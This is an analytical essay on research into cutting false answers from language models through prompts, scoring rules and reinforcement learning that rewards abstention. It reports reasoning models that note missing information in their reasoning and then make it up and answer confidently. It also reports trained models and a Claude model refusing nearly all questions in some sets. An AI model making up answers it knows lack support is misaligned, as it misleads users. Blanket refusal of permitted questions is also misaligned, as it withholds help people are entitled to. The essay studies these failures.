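Both of Wang and colleagues' prompts included the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words", which discourages abstaining, and neither stated the confidence threshold. The *Nature* rubric included the threshold and an instruction to abstain below it. The questions also differed, since SimpleQA tests recall while the other benchmarks mostly test reasoning. The samples from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K were small, at 128 questions per penalty.

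### Paying the model to abstain

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that wording matters. Its prompt asks for a confidence score with each answer, announces payoffs (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know") and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure.

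Zong and colleagues designed the experiment to test selectivity directly. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The main questions came from PopQA, a benchmark with many questions about obscure people and things. For comparison, they tried the question alone and the question with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. In the table, the shares of questions answered right and wrong come from multiplying out the reported coverage and error figures.

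| Model | Prompt | Answered | Right | Wrong (share of all questions) | Wrong as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | Plain "I don't know" | 29% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 20% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain "I don't know" | 70% | 48% | 23% | 33% |
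| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 48% | 23% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 31% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain "I don't know" | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 22% | 23% | 52% |

I-CALM reduced the share of given answers that were wrong for all three models, so it did more than make them answer less often. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. Still, no model got its error rate on the questions it answered below 30%, the maximum that a 70% confidence threshold should allow.

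The effect of the plain instruction varied widely between models. It worked about as well as I-CALM for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, halved GPT-5 mini's correct answers, and made Llama 3 8B decline all but one question in 500. A developer who tested such an instruction on one model would learn little about how another would respond.

A simpler method, which ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and keeps the highest, does about as well as I-CALM on the newer models. When both methods kept the same number of answers, the share wrong for GPT-5 mini was 32% with the ranking and 36% with I-CALM. For Gemini, the two were within a percentage point of each other. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves the quality of abstention by 28.7% over this method, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. That figure averages an 8% decline for GPT-5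 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

With the payoffs removed from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and withheld many more answers that would have been right. The principles mattered most for Gemini and Llama, which had responded weakly to the payoffs.

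GPT-5 mini's decisions about when to answer had little to do with the arithmetic of the payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. (These runs seem to have left out the principles, which would explain why the share is above 36%.) Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the share to 28.5%. With that reward the model should never have answered, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right.

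This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the size of a penalty hardly matters. It also suggests that developers may reduce false claims more by rewarding abstention than by penalizing errors, although the two are equivalent in theory. Kalai and colleagues also rewarded abstention, but they report that a small trial with penalties gave similar results, so an explicit threshold may matter more than either.

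### Questions that have no answer

All the questions so far had a right answer. Real users also ask questions that nobody could answer as they stand, such as how much of a drug to give a dog, without mentioning the weight that the dose depends on. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing such questions, including ones with false premises or missing details. They made some of the datasets by deleting necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems.

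Abstention scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better. For example, Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama, were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were trained from, even on mathematics and science. The reasoning models often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable without reporting it in their answers.

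A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) increased abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using one in practice, but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Their main metric is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. They also checked what share of abstentions were appropriate, and this was generally high. A system prompt is a real improvement only if that share stays high as abstentions increase.

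These results are about early reasoning models. The four models in the *Nature* experiment also reason, and stating a threshold usually made them abstain more. The two findings are compatible because the *Nature* experiment used answerable questions and included an explicit instruction to abstain.

### A test that constant refusal would pass

Some researchers report preventing hallucination almost completely in experiments. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate, a program that can block the model's answer. The gate averages three scores between 0 and 1: how closely three responses to the question agree, how little the response changes when the question is reworded, and how much of the response overlaps with any text supplied. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

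The main test put 50 questions, ten in each of five groups, to three older OpenAI models. Only one group was answerable. In the others, the supplied text lacked the answer or contradicted itself, and some prompts demanded a confident reply regardless. With no intervention, GPT-4o answered 30% of all the questions when it should have abstained. The instruction alone reduced that to zero, as did the instruction and gate together.

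A model that refused every question would also make no false claims, and it would score 80% overall because 40 of the 50 questions called for abstention. GPT-4o-mini scored the same with the gate alone, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 76%. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 98%, so they were selective about which of these questions they refused. But only the ten answerable questions can show whether a model is too cautious. The reported 10% rate of needless abstention is one question, which is very weak evidence of how often the method would withhold good answers in use.

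Hintsanen also ran a larger test with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The space for supporting text was left empty for each question, and the correct response was always to abstain. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on every question and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62%. With the gate, all three abstained on 98–100%.

That test can't show whether the system abstains at the right times, because it counts every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. A program that printed "I don't know" without reading the question would get a perfect score, while the share of given answers counted as wrong is 100% however few the model gives. The empty space also helps the gate, because it automatically makes one of the gate's three scores zero. Hintsanen describes the test as a measure of whether the system enforces abstention, which is fair.

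On the main test, when two supplied passages contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often picked one and repeated it consistently, and the gate let 70% of these answers through. A check based on agreement can miss an unreliable answer that the model repeats consistently, whether the model is recalling a fact or reading one.

### The price in correct answers

Where researchers report enough detail, we can calculate how many wrong answers a method prevented for each right answer lost. The last column shows what this ratio would have been if the same model had withheld answers at random on the same questions.

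| Method | Model | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost | The same, withholding at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement check | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Agreement check | GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Agreement check | Grok 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Agreement check | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| I-CALM | GPT-5 mini | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| I-CALM | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| I-CALM | Llama 3 8B | 4.8 | 2.2 |
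| Plain "I don't know" | GPT-5 mini | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Plain "I don't know" | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Plain "I don't know" | Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The figures for the agreement check are rough, especially for Opus 4.5, which lost only about three right answers per 100 questions. They also depend on how hard the questions were, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the methods. But every method except the plain instruction to Llama did clearly better than chance.

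Whether avoiding wrong answers justifies losing some right ones depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement check loses the most right answers per wrong answer avoided of any method in the table, but it is still worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right one does good. That probably includes most people who ask factual questions. On easier questions, a model would lose more right answers for each wrong one avoided, because it makes fewer errors and has more right answers to lose.

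Prompting can therefore reduce false claims on short factual questions, and by more than withholding answers at random would. The evidence is strongest for recent models given a threshold or a reward for abstaining, and weak when the prompt only mentions a penalty. Even the best models don't reach the accuracy that a strict threshold requires. Few users will write such prompts, so most would benefit only if developers supplied them or trained models to behave that way without them.

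## Does training with credit for abstention reduce false claims?

Instead of relying on prompts, a developer can use the scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. This works wherever a program or another model can check the answers, which includes trivia and much of mathematics. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model answers the same question several times and a grader scores each response. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

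Suppose a model gives eight responses to one question, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". The table shows how far the score for each kind of response is from the group's average.

| Response | Number in the group | Binary scoring | Error penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.875 | +1.375 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.125 | +0.375 |

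GRPO usually divides these figures by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes their size but not their sign. Binary scoring discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. With the penalty, abstaining scores above average, so the model will abstain more often on questions like this one.

The penalty doesn't always favour abstaining. If five of the responses were right, one wrong and two "I don't know", the average score would be 0.5 and abstaining would score below it. In general, training makes abstention more likely when the share of attempted answers that are right is below the threshold t, and less likely when it is above. That share is a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right.

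Terven and colleagues point out that the penalty has no effect on this comparison if every response in the group is an answer. With one right answer and seven wrong ones, for example, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same figures with or without the penalty. So a model that never says "I don't know" can't learn to say it from the reward alone.

Because the grader has the correct answers, training can discourage even mistakes that a model repeats every time, which an agreement check would miss. But nobody grades the model's answer to a new question before the user sees it, so the model will abstain at the right times only if it has learned to connect abstaining with some internal sign of doubt.

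### Training with binary rewards

If scoring is a cause of hallucination, training with binary rewards should make models guess more. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by training four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned nothing. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

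The researchers then gave the models questions that nobody could answer, such as word problems with a missing quantity. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training. Refusals fell for every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions, two mathematical and one factual. However, the models rarely declined even before training, so the training can't have caused most of their false answers.

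Zhepei Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on answerable questions in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. Abstentions fell from 15% of questions to zero. Right answers rose from 40.1% to 42.8%, and wrong ones from 44.5% to 57.2%.

When the model also received retrieved documents, binary rewards again removed nearly all abstentions, but wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 39.5%. The model had become much better at finding the right answer in the documents, which outweighed the extra guessing. Binary rewards therefore seem to eliminate abstention reliably, but they increase false claims only if accuracy doesn't improve enough to compensate.

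Terven and colleagues compared binary rewards with error-penalising rewards in earlier runs with three models and two sets of factual questions. Models trained with the error penalty had better penalised scores in all six comparisons. But five of their six scores were still below zero, so in those five cases the model would have scored higher by never answering.

These experiments provide more direct evidence than a survey of benchmarks could that scoring encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues claim. They show that a binary reward can remove abstentions a model would otherwise make, but not that binary rewards are the main source of false claims, since Llama was already wrong on 44.5% of the questions before this training. Because they concern rewards in training, they also provide little evidence about whether leaderboards affect what developers do.

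### How much credit abstaining should earn

A developer has to decide how much reward to give an abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. This threshold is 50% when *a* is zero and lower when *a* is negative, though abstaining still earns more than a wrong answer as long as *a* is above −1.

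Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 examples with different values of a. The first dataset, MedMCQA, has four-option questions from medical entrance exams, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The first row of the table gives results with that option in the prompt but no training. The other rows are for models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

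| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / unanswered | Qwen: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | – | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

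An abstention reward of −0.5 gives a model no reason to abstain here, because a blind guess between four options has a 25% chance of being right. With a reward of 0.3, Granite learned to abstain from every question. It was right 47% of the time when it had to answer, so it went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing as the threshold rose past that average. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would behave in much the same way, although the few answers Granite gave at a threshold of 50% were more accurate than its average.

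Qwen was more selective. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, 18% of the trained model's answers were wrong, compared with 29% for the prompt alone. But it also gave far fewer right answers. With an error penalty of 1, the two versions would score almost the same, about 38 points per 100 questions, so training was an improvement only if an abstention is worth more than zero. With a neutral reward, the trained Qwen gave fewer right answers than the prompt alone and about as many wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

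On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite hardly ever abstained even when the prompt explicitly allowed it, and its abstention rate was zero after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25. One would expect this if the groups contained almost no abstentions to compare with the answers. Wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, but only because the model got better at mathematics.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, and then trained it with a reward of −0.5. The resulting model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left 39% unanswered. They describe this as halving wrong answers while losing 10 points of accuracy, compared with the original model. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, and it produced 66% right answers and 34% wrong ones. Per 100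 questions, the model that had learned to abstain gave 31 fewer right answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones. When it did answer, it was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Another version replaced only the answers that the original model had got wrong. In this version, the reward for abstaining mostly affected how often the model answered. As the reward rose from −0.95 to zero, the share of mathematics problems left unanswered rose from 5% to 96%, but the share of given answers that were wrong fell only from 73% to 51%.

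In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues found that results were less sensitive to the reward for abstaining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieved documents, using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. With these rewards, the model left 15%, 24% and 34% of all questions unanswered, and answered 27%, 19% and 16% incorrectly. They conclude that a reward of zero is best, but the score they used also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest.

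The grader can matter more than the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained from about 96% of questions and got none right. The simpler grader presumably marked many correct answers wrong because of their wording, so answering earned less reward on average than abstaining.

### Reinforcement learning with neutral credit

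An older approach trains the model on examples of when to abstain. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on questions it can't answer, with "I don't know" as the correct response. In the version that Wei and colleagues used as a comparison, the model answered each training question 256 times, and they changed the target to "I don't know" if every answer was wrong. These labels are based on which questions the model could answer before training, so they can go out of date as training changes what it can answer.

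Another option is to penalise "I don't know" less in pretraining, but Santosh Vempala has cautioned that this may have unwanted effects. Jha and colleagues' random replacements were a much smaller change, made in post-training, and they report that accuracy fell for both models.

The main TruthRL method instead uses reinforcement learning with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The next table compares it with the alternatives for Llama 3.1 8B, without retrieved documents. All the training used CRAG. The lower half of the table shows average results on three other question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

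| Questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Prompt only | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 53% |
| CRAG | R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 60% |
| CRAG | Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 57% |
| CRAG | TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 30% |
| Other three | Prompt only | 29.5% | 55.9% | 14.6% | 65% |
| Other three | R-Tuning | 17.9% | 31.5% | 50.6% | 64% |
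| Other three | Binary reward | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0% | 65% |
| Other three | TruthRL | 28.4% | 21.9% | 49.7% | 44% |

These results are much better than Jha and colleagues'. Compared with the same training under a binary reward, TruthRL avoided ten wrong answers on CRAG for each right answer it lost, and about seven on the other question sets. Withholding answers at random would have avoided between one and two wrong answers for each right answer lost. R-Tuning also reduced wrong answers, but it lost so many right ones that its answers were less reliable than before on CRAG and no more reliable on the other sets.

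With retrieved documents, TruthRL raised correct answers on CRAG from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut wrong ones from 43.5% to 19.4%, so abstaining doesn't account for all of the drop in false claims. On comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, correct answers rose from 50% to 69%, while abstentions rose by only four points.

The method worked worst on MuSiQue, where each question requires several steps of reasoning. Without documents, Llama got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong after training. Its wrong answers had fallen by three quarters, but with an error penalty of 1 it would still have scored better by never answering.

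### Abstaining in unfamiliar subjects

The three other question sets in that comparison are also short factual questions, so they test transfer only to fairly similar data. Mathematics is a harder test, because a model trained to abstain on obscure facts might start abstaining on everything. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the TruthRL model left 2.7% unanswered, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. The R-Tuning model declined to answer 91% of the same problems. The original model had solved 83% of the full set, so R-Tuning had trained it to withhold many answers it could have given.

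Shi and colleagues studied transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics to factual questions. They replaced 10% of the mathematics problems used in training with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. After training on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, compared with 1% after training on ordinary problems alone. Accuracy on solvable mathematics problems mostly fell by five percentage points or less, but it fell by as much as ten on a set of 40 competition problems.

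Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That may be right, but they didn't test any factual questions that had answers. A model that had become reluctant to answer any factual question would also decline 94% of the unanswerable questions, and the R-Tuning result on GSM8K shows that training can produce such blanket refusal.

Their remedy also leaves some incentive to guess. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" still earned zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. The remedy could teach a model to notice when a question lacks information, but not to abstain when it is likely to get a solvable problem wrong.

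### Training compared with a confidence cut-off

A developer could skip this training and instead withhold the answers in which the existing model has least confidence. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with prompting and other training methods, but not with such a cut-off. They found that, before training, Llama gave fewer wrong answers when they took a majority vote over more of its responses, so those responses already carried some information about which answers were right. We therefore can't tell how much of TruthRL's improvement a confidence cut-off could have matched.

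Terven and colleagues compared prompting Qwen3-14B with training it, testing at thresholds of 65% and 85% that they hadn't used in training. With only a prompt stating the threshold, the model answered 79% of trivia questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. They then trained it in four ways that differed in how they grouped responses and varied the threshold. All four were a large improvement on the prompt, with the model answering between 28% and 46% of the questions and getting between 22% and 31% of those answers wrong.

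Training with credit for abstention wasn't clearly better than using a confidence cut-off. The filter described earlier, which rescaled the original model's confidence, answered 20% of the questions and got 23% of those wrong. The best of the four trained models answered more questions (28%) with a similar error rate (22%). But the filter had the better average penalised score because it adjusted how many questions it answered to the threshold. It answered 40% of questions at the 65% threshold and almost none at 85%, where few of its answers were reliable enough. Between those thresholds, the share of questions the trained model answered fell by only two percentage points.

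A model whose training reward ignored the stated threshold adjusted its coverage about as much as the model rewarded according to the threshold, so there is no sign that the threshold-based reward taught the model to follow the threshold. Training with that reward mainly made the model more cautious in general.

The results from reinforcement learning are also rather noisy. Terven and colleagues used 504 questions and repeated each of the four kinds of training with three random seeds, and the version that did best depended on the seed. The filter that judges the model's answers, which they trained on 2,000 questions, gave a more consistent gain in less than a tenth of the total training time. But on the second question set, NQ-Open, the best reinforcement-learning version was wrong on 49% of the answers it gave, compared with 64% for the filter at about the same coverage. No method did better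 on NQ-Open than never answering.

Strict grading may have made the training less effective. Terven and colleagues gave credit only for exact matches with a list of accepted answers. They checked 150 responses by hand and found 40 that were right but had been marked wrong. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so this isn't an estimate of the overall grading error. But mistakes like these make abstaining look better than it should.

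### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, and leave the decision about when to abstain for later. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence.

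Not every penalty for inaccurate confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty at the same weight, a model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by guessing honestly. A certainly false answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, would earn about −0.23 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with supporting paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to deal with incomplete evidence. The table gives results on complete HotpotQA questions and averages for six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

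| Model and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC / calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy / AUROC / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Binary reward, stated | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Binary reward, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% / 0.72 / 0.36 | 53.9% / 0.60 / 0.42 |
| Confidence reward, stated | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

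After training with binary rewards, the model's stated confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Training with the confidence reward fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the binary-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

On HotpotQA, the probabilities that the binary-trained model gave to the words of its answers ranked answers slightly better than the confidence that Damani and colleagues had trained. So those probabilities contained information about which answers were right that was missing from the model's stated confidence. On the six other datasets, the trained confidence was better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60, which suggests that training can do more than put an existing signal into words. The new reward brought a smaller gain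 when they trained on mathematics, raising AUROC on other subjects from 0.52 to 0.60.

This method doesn't remove any false claims by itself, because the model always answers. A developer would still have to choose a confidence cut-off and withhold the answers below it. Outside HotpotQA, the calibration error is 0.21, so answers given with 80% confidence could easily be right much less than 80% of the time.

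These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning with credit for abstention mostly teaches a model to abstain when it is already uncertain. That can be very useful, since in TruthRL's results it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. The evidence that training makes a model better at separating right answers from wrong ones is strongest when the training target is confidence or correctness itself, as with Damani and colleagues' reward and Terven and colleagues' add-on. Settling whether TruthRL also does this would require comparing it with a filter on the original model at the same coverage.

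### From small models to frontier systems

Nearly all of these models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and frontier systems are much larger. Wei and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes. The table gives error rates on CRAG with retrieved documents, as a share of all questions.

| Model | Wrong before TruthRL | Wrong after TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 19.4% |
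| Qwen2.5 32B | 27.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The larger models improved less than the smaller Llama models, by about nine percentage points compared with about 24, mainly because they made fewer errors to start with. Averaged over all four question sets, the 70-billion-parameter model went from 29% wrong to 21% with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5, which Wei and colleagues didn't train, got 65% right and 28% wrong on the same sets. A frontier model of that generation therefore still made many errors that this kind of training might remove, though it would probably gain less than the 8-billion-parameter model did.

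Results could be better or worse for frontier models. Larger models may repeat more of their mistakes consistently, which would leave them with weaker signs of doubt to act on. Developers also train a single model on many kinds of tasks, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that binary rewards on mathematics problems could undo caution the model learned from factual questions. On the other hand, developers can use far more training and better graders than Terven and colleagues, who ran all their experiments on one machine, so that study's inconclusive results are only weak evidence that training would fail on a larger scale.

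## When false answers fall, where else do errors appear?

After training with credit for abstention, TruthRL's Llama model got 16% of CRAG's questions wrong, compared with 57% after the same training with binary rewards. But CRAG has only short factual questions, and its score takes no account of what people do after reading "I don't know". A lower error rate on such a test could come with higher costs in four other places:

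- The model may withhold answers that were right.
- It may make false claims in output that the test doesn't score, such as long answers, citations or later turns of a conversation.
- It may give a misleading impression of how sure it is.
- It may leave the user with more work or more risk.

To show that errors have moved to one of these places, a researcher has to change only the scoring and find more errors there than before. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to the common claim that better reasoning makes models less factual. In the 58 sources they reviewed, they found no case in which a single change both improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions. They point out that this doesn't rule out a trade-off.

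### Right answers withheld

Experiments have tied this cost to scoring. In the TruthRL comparison, neutral credit for abstaining cost about four right answers per 100 CRAG questions. (The agreement check on SimpleQA also withheld right answers, but that was a filter, not a change in scoring.)

It is much less clear how often this would happen to people asking about medicine or law. Qwen gave fewer right answers after Jha and colleagues rewarded it for abstaining on medical exam questions, but exam questions aren't requests for advice.

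Most of the other evidence from medicine concerns the opposite fault, too little caution. In AbstentionBench, models hardly ever abstained on medical cases with missing details. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 test in which researchers asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five health topics, including cancer and vaccines. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the problem is probably less common in ordinary use. More caution might have prevented some of the bad answers, but we can't tell from a count of bad answers how many good ones it would also have prevented.

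A model may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI, and attributes the refusals to Anthropic's protective policies. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure and another that included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, the model that took over when Fable 5 declined. A benchmark that gives credit for abstaining would need to separate policy refusals from admissions of uncertainty, or it would reward these refusals as if the model had recognised a gap in its knowledge.

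### Real sources that don't support the claim

The scoring experiments mostly used questions with one short answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested long answers instead. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each response, another language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, until there have been three turns.

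The prompts require the model to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside coding, an automated grader takes up to five claims from each response and searches for the cited sources, reading the full text where necessary. It checks whether each source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination even if it is true, so the measure covers more than false claims. For coding, the grader looks for packages and functions that don't exist.

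The table shows the effect of web search on the research questions, as a share of the claims checked. The last column is the share of claims with either fault minus the share with a bad reference.

| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Source doesn't support the claim | Either fault | Real source that doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
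| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus 4.5's unsupported claims fell much less than its invented references. That's true proportionally (65% compared with 82%), but the unsupported claims fell more in percentage points.

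GPT-5.2 is the more worrying case because search removed over three quarters of its bad references, but the share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them fell only from 47.2% to 46.2%. A test that checked only whether references exist would have shown a large improvement and missed nearly all of these unsupported claims.

Fan and colleagues changed the models' access to search, not the scoring, so their results can't show that penalising wrong answers pushes errors into citations. They do show that two measures of the same fault can change differently. This may be partly because paper titles appear widely online, while the details are often only in the full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are mainly available as PDFs.

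The grader is accurate enough to measure the large differences in the table. On claims from ten responses, the grader agreed with the human labels 97% of the time on whether a source existed and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two humans agreed on about 93% of claims for both questions.

Search also helped in some subjects much more than in others. Averaged over all four fields, it cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. But GPT-5.2 did no better on legal cases (33.5% without search and 35.6% with it), and Opus 4.5's coding errors rose from 25.7% to 29.0% of responses, a difference that could be due to chance.

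Studies of news answers have also found sourcing problems. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in one study, 72% of Gemini's answers had a wrong or missing attribution, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. According to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*, Gemini often attributed a claim to one source and linked to another, or to none. A later Gemini model had the highest accuracy of the four in the SimpleQA experiment. The results don't conflict, because the versions differ, but I wouldn't use a short-answer score to predict how well a chatbot cites its sources.

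### Fewer false claims or fewer claims?

The hallucination rate for long answers depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI tested seven of its models without web browsing, their rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on the concept questions in LongFact, a test of long factual answers, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, which uses biographies. GPT-5-thinking's rate on HalluHard's research questions was 87.3%.

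Much of that gap comes from what the tests include. LongFact covers well-documented subjects, while half of HalluHard's research questions are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations. HalluHard also fails a true claim if the model cites the wrong source for it.

These tests usually report the share of claims that are false, which a model can lower by saying less. Suppose four of the 20 claims in a biography are false. If the model leaves out the ten claims it is least sure of, and three of those are false, the share of false claims falls from 20% to 10%, but the reader also loses seven true claims. The model could instead make its claims vaguer, for example by giving a decade of birth rather than a date.

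Fan and colleagues sample a fixed number of claims from each response, which makes models that write different amounts more comparable. But a model that made only vague, safe claims would still score well.

The share of false claims can also fall while their number rises. When Fan and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on the legal questions, its hallucination rate fell from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the model made more claims, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 550 to about 650. For GPT-5.2, switching from no reasoning to high effort reduced both the share and the number.

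Saying less doesn't reliably make an answer more accurate. The Open Data Institute, a UK organisation, tested models on questions about government services and found that models given examples to follow said less and became less accurate.

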